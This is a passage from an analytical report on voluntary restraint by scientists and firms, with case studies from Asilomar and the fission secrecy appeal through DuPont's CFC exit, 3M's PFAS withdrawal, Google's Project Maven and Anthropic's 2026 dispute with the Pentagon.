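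Scientists had less to gain from breaking the halt because they shared funders and journals. The NIH supported laboratories in Europe and the United States. Scientists earned credit for a discovery by publishing the evidence and letting others confirm it, so anyone who secretly performed a deferred experiment would have had to reveal it to get credit. However, the 1974 letter did not ask funders or journals to punish anyone, and the NIH imposed its conditions only after the conference. During the halt, funders and journals influenced scientists mostly through what scientists expected them to do. They would have had no such influence over a secret weapons laboratory, which needs neither grants nor publications.

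The halt was short. The letter promised a meeting within months, and biological containment then gave scientists a safer way to do much of what they had planned. A laboratory that waited could still make a discovery later, though it risked losing priority. That risk was small if its competitors waited too.

Commercial pressure was weak but growing. Peter Lobban, a Stanford graduate student, had proposed using bacteria to manufacture human hormones as early as 1969, but Boyer's company, Genentech, was not founded until 1976. Several groups then raced to clone the insulin gene, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules during the race. Yi treats the breach as evidence that the rules did little to control commercially driven competition. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubted that the same approach would work for later disputes, partly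 because economic self-interest had become so strong. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* likewise distinguishes scientific rivals, who may restrain themselves, from commercial rivals, who rarely do.

Finally, the experimenters were the first people at risk. Biologists in the early 1970s still sucked cultures into pipettes by mouth, and one group of NIH laboratories commemorated scientists who had died of infections caught at work. The argument for racing rivals is weaker when an accident mainly threatens the people in the room, because a laboratory that stops protects its own staff even if every competitor continues.

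All of these conditions were present together in 1974, so the case cannot show which of them was necessary.

### Whether a collective halt is unilateral

The letter's signatories announced that they were deferring the experiments and invited others to join. The letter was not binding, and the signatories did not make their own restraint depend on anyone else's. Their restraint was therefore unilateral towards everyone who had not signed, though it may look more like an agreement because the rest of the field also halted.

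The eleven signatories were in a different position because each could expect the other ten to stop. They had agreed in a small group before any of them committed publicly, which removed the doubts about one another that can prevent cooperation in a stag hunt. Berg's postponement in 1971 is a clearer example of stopping alone, and other laboratories were preparing to ignore it.

### What the organisers left out

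The conference covered accidents but not deliberate misuse, and its agenda excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. On the third day, participants received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technology alone, and it wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. Participants did not formally discuss the letter.

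Berg and Singer say they deliberately left ethical and legal questions off the Asilomar agenda because time was short and the applications were still speculative. Berg adds that the scientists had to decide about experiments that laboratories were already planning, and that raising the alarm themselves won them the public's trust. Critics object that the people who defined the risk also wanted to resume the research. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is this model of scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule.

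The narrow agenda probably helped the participants to agree. They could match a weakened bacterium to an estimated risk of infection, but no laboratory precaution would have settled who should be allowed to alter human genes. The narrow agenda also meant that the agreement offered no protection against someone who wanted to cause harm. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* records that Rice University, Stanford and the Science History Institute organised an anniversary meeting fifty years later, and that this time the programme included biological weapons.

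### Fission, bird flu and mirror bacteria

An earlier attempt by physicists to withhold their findings failed. German chemists had just discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, when Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris about it in February 1939. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, a bomb might be possible, and Szilard wanted physicists to keep such findings from Nazi Germany. Joliot-Curie's group detected the neutrons and published in March. Szilard's circle appealed again by cable, but Joliot-Curie declined, pointing out that reports of American work had already appeared. In April his group published an estimate of how many neutrons each split released.

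Szilard's appeal, like the one in 1974, involved only a few laboratories, but the two had little else in common. Szilard asked scientists to withhold their results, not to pause their research, so a group that complied would keep working while somebody else took the credit. He could not tell them when they would be able to publish. The danger lay in a future war, and the experimenters faced no special danger from the work. No funder or journal had authority over the laboratories in both Paris and New York.

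In 1940, American physicists succeeded in restricting publication on fission by working through the journals. Editors sent papers on fission to a committee of scientists, which asked authors to hold back sensitive results. This removed much of the incentive to defy the restrictions. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission papers had vanished from American journals and urged Stalin to start work on a bomb.

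The influenza pause of 2012 resembled Asilomar more closely. Two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day halt to such experiments, which ended up lasting a year. The field was small, the leading rivals had signed, and many researchers depended on the same American funder. When the pause ended in January 2013, those with American funding still had to wait for new government rules. From 2014 to 2017, the United States also suspended funding for certain experiments that could make influenza and two other kinds of virus more dangerous.

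In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* called on researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and on funders not to support the work, unless compelling evidence showed that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The molecules of mirror bacteria would be mirror images of those in natural life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them and natural predators might be unable to digest them. Some of the scientists, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had earlier worked towards creating mirror cells.

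Unlike the Asilomar halt, this restraint has no expected end, so it is closer to a renunciation. It is also easier to accept, because the scientists thought nobody would be able to make a mirror bacterium for at least a decade, and many uses of mirror molecules do not require a living mirror cell. The long timeline also makes it a weak counterexample to the view that rivals will do whatever work one party gives up, since no rival can do this work yet. A harder test would be whether scientists still held back when a laboratory was within a year or two of success.

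## Chemical makers that gave up a profitable product

Two American chemical companies have given up products that brought in hundreds of millions of dollars a year, although Paul Berg doubted that a halt like the one on recombinant DNA experiments would work where economic self-interest was strong. In 1988 DuPont announced that it would phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. 3M said in 2000 that it would stop making PFOS, the chemical behind its Scotchgard stain repellents, and in 2022 that it would stop making the whole family of chemicals PFOS belongs to. No law required the companies to go so far, but each had reason to think its product would soon be worth less.

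### How a firm's calculation differs from a state's

A firm suffers very little of the harm its product does to the public, so H in the ledger is close to zero. It worries about losing sales to rivals rather than about the damage those sales will do. Substitutes, expected regulation and liability can all lower the cost of stopping relative to continuing.

A substitute lets the firm keep some of its customers. If the substitute is hard to make, the firm may earn more from it than from the original, because fewer competitors can offer it.

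Expected regulation reduces how much a firm gives up by dropping a product, because it shortens the time the product can earn money. A firm that makes $100 million a year from a product and expects a ban in five years gives up at most $500 million by stopping today, however long the product might otherwise have sold. If the ban will also cover competitors, they can sell the product to the firm's former customers only until it takes effect.

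A firm deciding whether to keep selling a product should count only the liability that further sales would add, because it will face claims over past sales even if it stops. A large settlement for past pollution can still influence the decision, since managers can use it to estimate what future sales might cost them.

### The ozone hypothesis and the aerosol ban

Researchers at General Motors discovered CFCs in the 1920s. The chemicals were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers began using them in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents. In *There's Money in the Air*, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report that by the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

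In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Three years earlier, scientists had suggested that losing 1% of the ozone would cause 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

DuPont asked the government to wait two or three years for better evidence, and helped pay for research. It also promised to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment". The promise did not depend on what other producers did. DuPont gave up little at the time by making it, since the company could judge for itself which research was credible, but the promise gave critics a standard to hold the company to.

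Companies and consumers began giving up CFC aerosols before the government banned them. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols, and other large brands followed, putting as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs as propellants except in essential uses, and American aerosol production fell by nearly 95%, according to Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. He attributes the public's response to a frightening and easily pictured harm, and to how little people lost by giving up spray cans.

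The European Community refused to follow the American ban. Its governments considered the science speculative and feared job losses, and the British government was close to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost about 20% of the global market because of the ban. The manufacturers then had too much capacity, and their CFC prices, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat for more than a decade.

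In 1982, members of the American delegation to international talks said that they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had learned since. But the ban gave American companies less to lose from a worldwide rule. When the United States began to press for international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to adopt a ban that it already had.

### Why cutting CFCs alone would have paid

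In the late 1980s the EPA estimated what the United States would gain from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required a 50% cut in CFCs, and what it would gain by making the same cuts alone. Sunstein tabulates the results in billions of 1985 dollars.

| Effect on the United States | It acts alone | The treaty takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

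Most of the benefit of controlling CFCs came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA projected that without controls, ozone loss would cause more than five million American deaths from skin cancer by 2165. Industry could replace CFCs fairly cheaply. The United States also accounted for nearly half of world consumption in the mid-1970s, enough for its own cuts to protect its people. Without controls, the ozone layer would shrink by 15.7% by 2050. American cuts alone would limit the loss to 10.4%, and the treaty to 1.9%.

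American cuts alone would mainly have delayed the loss of ozone. The projected loss by 2100 was 50% without controls and 49% with only American cuts, because other countries' emissions would have grown so much. Under the Montreal Protocol, the projected loss was 1.2%.

The figures depend on how the EPA valued lives and on the low discount rate it applied to distant deaths. Sunstein concedes that the agency may have wanted to make the treaty look good. Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein in 2008, questioned whether cost-benefit analysis is reliable at all. But the estimated benefits of acting alone were 65 times the costs. If foreign producers had expanded enough to cancel nine-tenths of those benefits, the United States would still have received about $137 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion.

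Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States, because the country was better off stopping alone than if everyone continued. His estimate came too late to explain the 1978 ban, and because of the treaty, the country never had to make the full cut alone. The United States did go further than its partners in 1992, when President George H. W. Bush moved the American deadline for ending CFC production from 2000 to the end of 1995.

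### DuPont's turn to substitutes

DuPont stood to gain almost nothing financially from the health benefits that justified government action on CFCs. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified several replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Then the National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 16% to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. DuPont stopped funding research into replacements. Richard Heckert, who later became its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

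In 1985 British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence as CFC production was rising. Growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the American ban on CFC aerosols, and nearly every scenario they tested led to significant ozone loss. Steed also believed strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. That September DuPont publicly supported an international limit on CFCs, and the industry conceded it could develop substitutes within about five years.

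The commercial case had changed too. The two most widely used types, CFC-11 and CFC-12, had not been very profitable since the late 1970s. Producers expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them took advanced chemical engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in capital, which would keep most competitors out. Buyers could afford the higher price because the chemical was only a small part of a refrigerator's cost. But few would switch while cheap CFCs remained on sale, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs everywhere. It supported the Montreal Protocol once American officials assured it that the treaty would not favour European producers.

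CFCs made up only a small part of DuPont's revenue. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* put the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year. If DuPont still had about a quarter of it, CFCs brought in nearly $700 million, roughly 2% of its revenue of about $30 billion. The newspaper described DuPont as the leader in developing substitutes, though it faced intense competition from Japan and elsewhere. Replacements for the main uses, chiefly refrigeration, were still at least five years away.

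On 4 March 1988 Heckert told American senators that the evidence did not yet point to a need for dramatic cuts, according to *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace. Later that month, a panel that NASA had set up reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland, the panel's only industry member, and Steed recommended that DuPont curtail production. Senior management agreed in less than a week, and on 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

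### Whether DuPont followed the science or its own advantage

DuPont's executives said the science had settled the matter. One of them, Dwight Bedsole, told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. The timing partly supports him, because Heckert had opposed deep cuts only three weeks earlier and the panel's findings are the obvious reason he changed his mind. The decision also kept a promise the company had made in the mid-1970s.

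Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on advantage. They argue that DuPont had decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, so the panel's report only hastened a phase-out that had already begun. Managers knew that the findings would lead to faster regulation. DuPont's vice-president for external affairs warned colleagues that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted the company to get most of the credit. An executive at ICI said it had long been clear that such CFCs would eventually disappear. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, a Wall Street analyst said the phase-out should be good business.

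DuPont's conduct before 1988 also fits poorly with the claim that it simply followed the evidence. In 1986, when EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up, the company supported a freeze at existing levels. It later asked for a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. INSEAD's case study *DuPont's Choice* (2026) asks why the company did not act in the early 1970s. The lack of a market for substitutes is probably a large part of the answer, although the science was also weaker then.

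The panel's findings best explain why DuPont acted in March 1988, though it could afford to because of the substitutes. Nobody can tell what the company would have done if it had received the same findings without having substitutes to sell.

The substitutes were less profitable than DuPont had hoped. Electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether, which removed the most profitable part of the remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the extra profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce. DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand with HCFCs, replacements that do less damage to ozone, but Congress restricted them. Another replacement, HFC-134a, is a powerful greenhouse gas. But by then DuPont had an interest in faster regulation, and in 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the timetable. The treaty has since ended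 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

### 3M's withdrawal of PFOS in 2000

PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are a large family of chemicals with very strong carbon-fluorine bonds. They resist heat, water and oil, and barely break down in the environment. 3M used one of them, PFOS, and related compounds in Scotchgard, food packaging and firefighting foam.

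3M announced on 16 May 2000 that it would phase out this chemistry, which accounted for about 2% of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales (3M 2000). Higgins (2003), in *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS*, puts the affected sales at $320 million. The phase-out also covered PFOA, a related chemical. DuPont had long bought PFOA from 3M, according to Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001), and then began to make its own.

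3M discovered PFOS and PFOA in the general blood supply in 1997, according to a Minnesota Public Radio timeline (2005). In a 1998 study, most offspring of rats given regular doses of PFOS died within four days. By 1999 the company knew that both chemicals were toxic, persisted in the environment and built up in living things. Rich Purdy, a 3M scientist, resigned in February 2000, partly because he believed the company had not reported all its findings to the EPA.

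Three months later a 3M executive called the discovery of PFOS in blood banks "a complete surprise". San Diego Earth Times' *The Scotchgard Papers* disputes this, citing more than 1,000 documents in the EPA's files. 3M later paid a $1.5 million penalty over 244 alleged violations of toxic substances law, several of which concerned its reporting on PFOS and similar compounds (Toner News' *3M to pay $1.5 million for EPA violations*). The company neither admitted nor denied the violations.

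3M called the decision voluntary and said the chemicals posed no threat to health, but EPA officials told The New York Times (2000) that they had pressed the company to act and would have moved to take the product off the market if it had not. Tim Sloan, a 3M employee, forwarded the article to colleagues with a joke that he too might get sick if he ate a third of a gram of PFOS a day. In public, EPA head Carol Browner said 3M deserved "great credit" for coming forward voluntarily (Textile World, *3M Phasing Out Chemical In Scotchgard*, 2000).

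The EPA would have struggled to ban PFOS. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, it had to show that an existing chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" and weigh the availability of substitutes and the economic consequences. Higgins points out that the agency had spent nearly ten years and compiled 45,000 pages of evidence to ban asbestos, and a court still struck the ban down. The evidence against PFOS was much thinner. He concludes that regulators had no real "hammer" to hold over 3M. They could still damage its reputation by publicly describing a chemical in people's carpets and popcorn bags as toxic and persistent.

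Lawsuits were a more plausible threat. Asbestos claims had bankrupted the manufacturer Johns-Manville even though the EPA's ban had failed. A plaintiff needs only to show that a product more likely than not caused an injury, and people have decades to discover injuries from a chemical that never breaks down. A 3M representative told Higgins that the company was not really concerned about liability, since people's exposure was far below the levels that had harmed animals. Higgins thought liability played at most a minor part and 3M's commitment to environmental responsibility mattered most. His article predates much of the litigation. Minnesota Public Radio reports that a worker at 3M's plant in Decatur, Alabama, sued in 2002 and that the plant's neighbours sued in 2004.

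Stopping was also easier for 3M because, as far as anyone knew, nobody else made PFOS. Competitors could sell other stain repellents but could not immediately take over the same product. 3M and several other manufacturers introduced alternatives within months, although some industrial uses still had no good replacement. 3M's share price rose slightly in the days after the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected a serious loss. In 2002, after 3M had left, the EPA issued two rules restricting new uses of these chemicals, which was much easier than banning a product that a large company was still defending.

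### 3M's exit from all PFAS

3M went on making other PFAS for another two decades. In December 2022 it announced that it would stop manufacturing all PFAS by the end of 2025 (3M, 2022). Sales of these products were about $1.3 billion a year, and earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation were roughly 16% of that, or about $210 million. The company expected the exit to cost between $1.3 billion and $2.3 billion, mostly in write-downs and other non-cash charges. It cited tightening regulation and changing expectations, but maintained that PFAS "can be safely made and used".

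By then the cost of past production far exceeded what the business earned. In June 2023 3M agreed to pay American public water suppliers between $10.5 billion and $12.5 billion by 2036. Even the lower figure equals about 50 years of profit at the 2022 rate. 3M would have owed this money whether or not it went on producing. But the claims made future production look much riskier, and regulators in several countries were lowering the permitted levels of PFAS and extending their rules to more of these chemicals.

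3M told investors in its annual report for 2025 that it had completed its exit from PFAS manufacturing at the end of that year. The wind-down eliminated 1,200 jobs worldwide, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026). 3M still had leftover stock, and its PFAS sales in the last quarter of 2025 were $226 million. ChemSec's *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026) found that 3M's annual sales of the PFAS it manufactured had more than doubled from 2024, possibly because customers were stocking up before the deadline.

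3M made less progress on its second aim, to "work to discontinue" the use of PFAS in its own products. ChemSec, a Swedish environmental organisation, counted almost 7,000 products from which the company had removed PFAS and about 14,000 that still contained them. Most of the changed products were abrasives and tapes. 3M has stopped making PFAS itself, and those still in its products come in parts it buys from suppliers, such as lithium-ion batteries, circuit boards and seals. Industry standards or regulations require some of these PFAS.

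### How voluntary the exits were

| | DuPont, 1988 | 3M, 2000 | 3M, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | CFCs | PFOS and related compounds | All remaining PFAS |
| Annual sales | Roughly $700 million | About $320 million | About $1.3 billion |
| Substitutes | Identified, but expensive and years away for the main uses | Available within months for many uses | Still missing for many parts |
| Main pressure | Tighter regulation of CFCs | EPA concern, reputation and possible lawsuits | Lawsuits and wider regulation |
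| Legal position | A signed treaty required a 50% cut | No ban, and little prospect of one | Restrictions on some PFAS, but no order to leave |

All three companies gave up a business they could survive without. They took years to leave, which let them finish existing contracts, help customers switch and recover something from their factories. Each company also had reason to think the profits would shrink if it stayed.

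3M's exit in 2000 was legally the most voluntary, because the EPA probably could not have forced it. 3M acted before the first lawsuits and before the science was settled, though only after regulators had seen the evidence and asked what it planned to do. By 2022 it was responding to pressure that had already cost it a great deal, or soon would, but it still chose to give up the whole family of chemicals, including many that no regulator had banned.

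DuPont's announcement went beyond the treaty, which required only half the cut and which most countries had yet to ratify. But the company had supported a treaty because its substitutes could not compete with cheap CFCs. It would have had little to gain by leaving the market if other producers could still sell CFCs without limit, so its exit is weak evidence that a firm will stop when nothing restrains its rivals. 3M could leave even if its rivals stayed, because it had less to gain from a substitute than DuPont did and more to fear from the product itself.

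## Firms that refused a customer or a use

DuPont and 3M stopped making a product. Several technology companies have instead kept their products but refused to sell them to particular customers or for particular uses in weapons, policing and surveillance. Much of the pressure to refuse came from employees and the public, whose opposition can harm a firm more than a profitable contract helps it.

### How a profitable contract can lose money

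A contract can offend people the firm depends on. Employees may resign, recruits may go elsewhere, and customers may switch to a competitor. In the ledger, these losses belong to C, the private cost of going on. The losses can affect the whole firm, while the income comes only from the contract.

Suppose a contract supplies a share s of a firm's profits, and keeping it would cost the firm a fraction d of its other profits. Refusing pays when d(1 − s) is greater than s, or equivalently:

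**d > s / (1 − s)**

If a contract brings in 1% of a firm's profits, refusing it is worthwhile if accepting it would cost the firm slightly more than 1% of its other profits. If the contract brings in 20%, the firm would have to lose more than 25% of its other profits. Above 50%, no loss of other business could outweigh the contract. Protests that worry a consumer electronics company may therefore have little effect on a specialist arms maker.

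The size of d depends partly on what competitors do. Engineers' threats to leave are more credible if another employer would refuse the work they object to, and customers can punish a firm only if they have an alternative. If every competitor accepts similar contracts, both groups lose much of their leverage.

The customer can also apply pressure, especially if it is a government with other contracts to award. When Google left a Pentagon project in 2018, defence-industry analysts told the Columbia Journalism Review that leaving would not help the company's chances of winning JEDI, a much larger cloud-computing contract.

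### The landmine component makers

Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) identified 47 American companies that had helped make antipersonnel mines, their components or the systems that deliver them. The organisation wrote to each company asking it to renounce any future involvement, and warned that a national campaign would publicise the companies' names and call on shareholders to act. Unusually, Human Rights Watch counted the refusals as well as the promises. Seventeen companies agreed, seventeen declined in writing, and thirteen did not reply in writing.

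In July 1996 Motorola became the first company to promise to "do everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts for antipersonnel mines. A film shot in 1995 had shown a Khmer Rouge guerrilla in Cambodia opening a Chinese mine that contained a Motorola chip, and an internal audit in 1996 confirmed that American mines contained its parts too. Motorola sent its plants a 40-page manual on the policy. Many of the other companies copied the wording of its promise.

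Dyno Nobel, an explosives maker, said that it might supply mine components again in unforeseen but legitimate circumstances. The Norwegian government owned a majority of its parent company and had banned mine production in Norway. Norwegian journalists asked the government whether it would allow Dyno Nobel to supply the components, and within days the company promised never to make them again.

The companies that declined gave several reasons:

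- Alliant Techsystems and CAPCO argued that making mines served the national interest.
- Quantic Industries said that whether to make such weapons was a political decision.
- Vishay Intertechnology said that it sold standard electronic parts, often through distributors, and could not control how buyers used them.
- Raytheon had sold the business that supplied its mine components, but said that it did not generally make formal promises to stay out of a line of business.

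Human Rights Watch was sceptical of the argument about standard parts, because other electronics companies had promised not to *knowingly* supply mine makers.

The size of a company's mine business only partly explains whether it agreed to renounce mines. Alliant, which won $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995, more than any other company, declined. General Electric also declined, although the contract database listed only $667,000 of mine work for it. Hughes Aircraft and Olin Ordnance, both weapons makers, agreed. Human Rights Watch thought that no company earned a significant share of its income from mines, so nearly all of the 47 companies could probably have afforded to renounce them.

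Most of the companies probably gave up little by making the promise, because American production of antipersonnel mines had ended by November 1996 and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more until at least 2004. But some did have work to give up. Motorola made its promise while production was still under way, and Plastics Products, a Minnesota firm, said that it would stop moulding mine parts for Accudyne, an Alliant subsidiary, and return the tooling. In April 2000 the organisation wrote again to 27 of the companies that had held out, but only Quantic changed its position, according to Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*. American production had still not resumed, so the pledges were untested, although Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Moves Toward Making New Landmines* (2005) reported the organisation's finding that the Pentagon was moving towards resuming it.

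### Google and Project Maven

In September 2017 Google won a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, an arrangement that helped to conceal its role. According to The Intercept (2018), Google executives told staff the contract was worth only $9 million, but the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year. Even that would have been about 0.2% of the 2017 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was roughly $111 billion.

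After journalists revealed the contract in March 2018, several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and nearly a dozen resigned. In the letter, the employees also argued that the project would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent" (quoted in AI Business, 2018). By the formula above, losing a fraction of a percent of its other profits would have cost Google more than the contract was worth. Google was also competing hard for a small number of AI specialists.

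On 1 June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, though it would finish the work due by March 2019. Six days later it published AI principles in which it promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose main purpose or use is to injure people or directly help to injure them. It also ruled out "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms". But it said it would continue to work with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training and recruitment.

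Other companies took over the work on Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes Palantir, a data analytics company, as the project's main industry partner since shortly after Google left. Anduril, a defence start-up, also won a Maven contract (Engadget's *Palmer Luckey's firm wins Pentagon drone AI contract* (2019)). Data Center Dynamics puts Microsoft's related contracts at $30 million and Amazon's at $20 million. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract by $795 million, to more than $1 billion, because it expected military demand to grow (DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir's Maven contract* (2025)). By March 2026 every American regional command was using the resulting system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

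### The end of Google's weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025, Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, nearly seven years after making them. In *Responsible AI*, the Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with shared values to build AI that "supports national security". The new principles still refer to international law and human rights, but they no longer list forbidden applications. Google instead judges case by case whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

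Hassabis and Manyika's argument resembles race logic because it uses foreign competition to justify dropping a restriction. The political setting had also changed. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the revision came weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. Because Google had made the pledge on its own, it could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

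In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal when it looked likely to go ahead, and the number later reached about a thousand. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that management told staff it was proud to work with the military.

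Current and former employees gave several explanations for their weaker influence. Layoffs had made workers more cautious, and companies hoped that AI could replace some engineers. After Maven, Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Some staff did not know about the deal. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, so employees who objected had few other large AI companies to move to.

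The agreement says that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But legal experts told Nolan that the wording imposes no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, added that Google would have to remove technical safeguards that prevented a lawful government use.

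### Facial recognition in 2020

In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd led to protests across the United States, three large companies restricted facial recognition within a few days. IBM (2020) told members of Congress that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". It also said it opposed the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Peters (2020) reported in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology* that the company would also stop research and development.

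Amazon and Microsoft made narrower commitments, which applied to police customers but left other buyers alone.

| Company | What it halted | Customers affected | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | General-purpose facial recognition, including research | All | Open-ended |
| Amazon | Use of its Rekognition service | Police | One year, extended in 2021 until further notice |
| Microsoft | Sales of facial recognition | American police departments | Until a national law governs the technology |

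Microsoft's condition depended on Congress, not on its competitors' actions. None of the three gave up a large part of its business. NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI continued to sell facial recognition to police. Clearview had built its business around police customers, so refusing them would have cost it most of its income.

IBM's 2020 commitment also covered only "general purpose" facial recognition, which left room for specialised systems. In 2023 IBM signed a contract worth about $70 million to provide Britain's Home Office with a biometric matching platform that included facial recognition. IBM said the contract was consistent with its commitment because the platform was not a general-purpose product and would not be used for mass surveillance. Whether the contract broke the commitment depends on how one reads "general purpose", but IBM was again selling facial recognition to a government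 for law enforcement.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and developed Claude Gov, a version of its AI for national security work. The company refused to allow the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI contractors to accept all lawful uses.

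The talks collapsed in February 2026. Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Military contractors must now certify that they do not use Claude in their work for the department. Thubron writes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic is reportedly the first American company to receive the label, which the government has more often applied to foreign adversaries.

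The department based its supply chain risk designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. One law focuses on adversaries that might sabotage a system, while the other covers any person able to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation (PJ Media, *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law*, 2026). In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found the designation under the first law to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026).

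On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that the model would not perform a task the military considered authorised and necessary. The court also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had read the word "manipulate" too broadly.

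As of late September 2026, the Pentagon could therefore continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Other federal agencies could still buy it. Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision and was considering further review.

OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the Pentagon after its talks with Anthropic broke down, and Google followed. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits, and its deal led to dissent among employees, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and at least one senior resignation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Public pressure in 2026 changed the terms of OpenAI's contract but did not end it.

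The Pentagon also showed how a powerful customer can increase what a firm loses by refusing. Anthropic already stood to lose its own contract, and the designation also lost it sales to defence contractors for their military work. Some contractors may find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether. A firm that would give up one contract to protect its reputation may decide differently if it could lose other customers too. Nolan reports that Google could cite this kind of legal and business risk as a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms.

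### Whether the pledges were public relations

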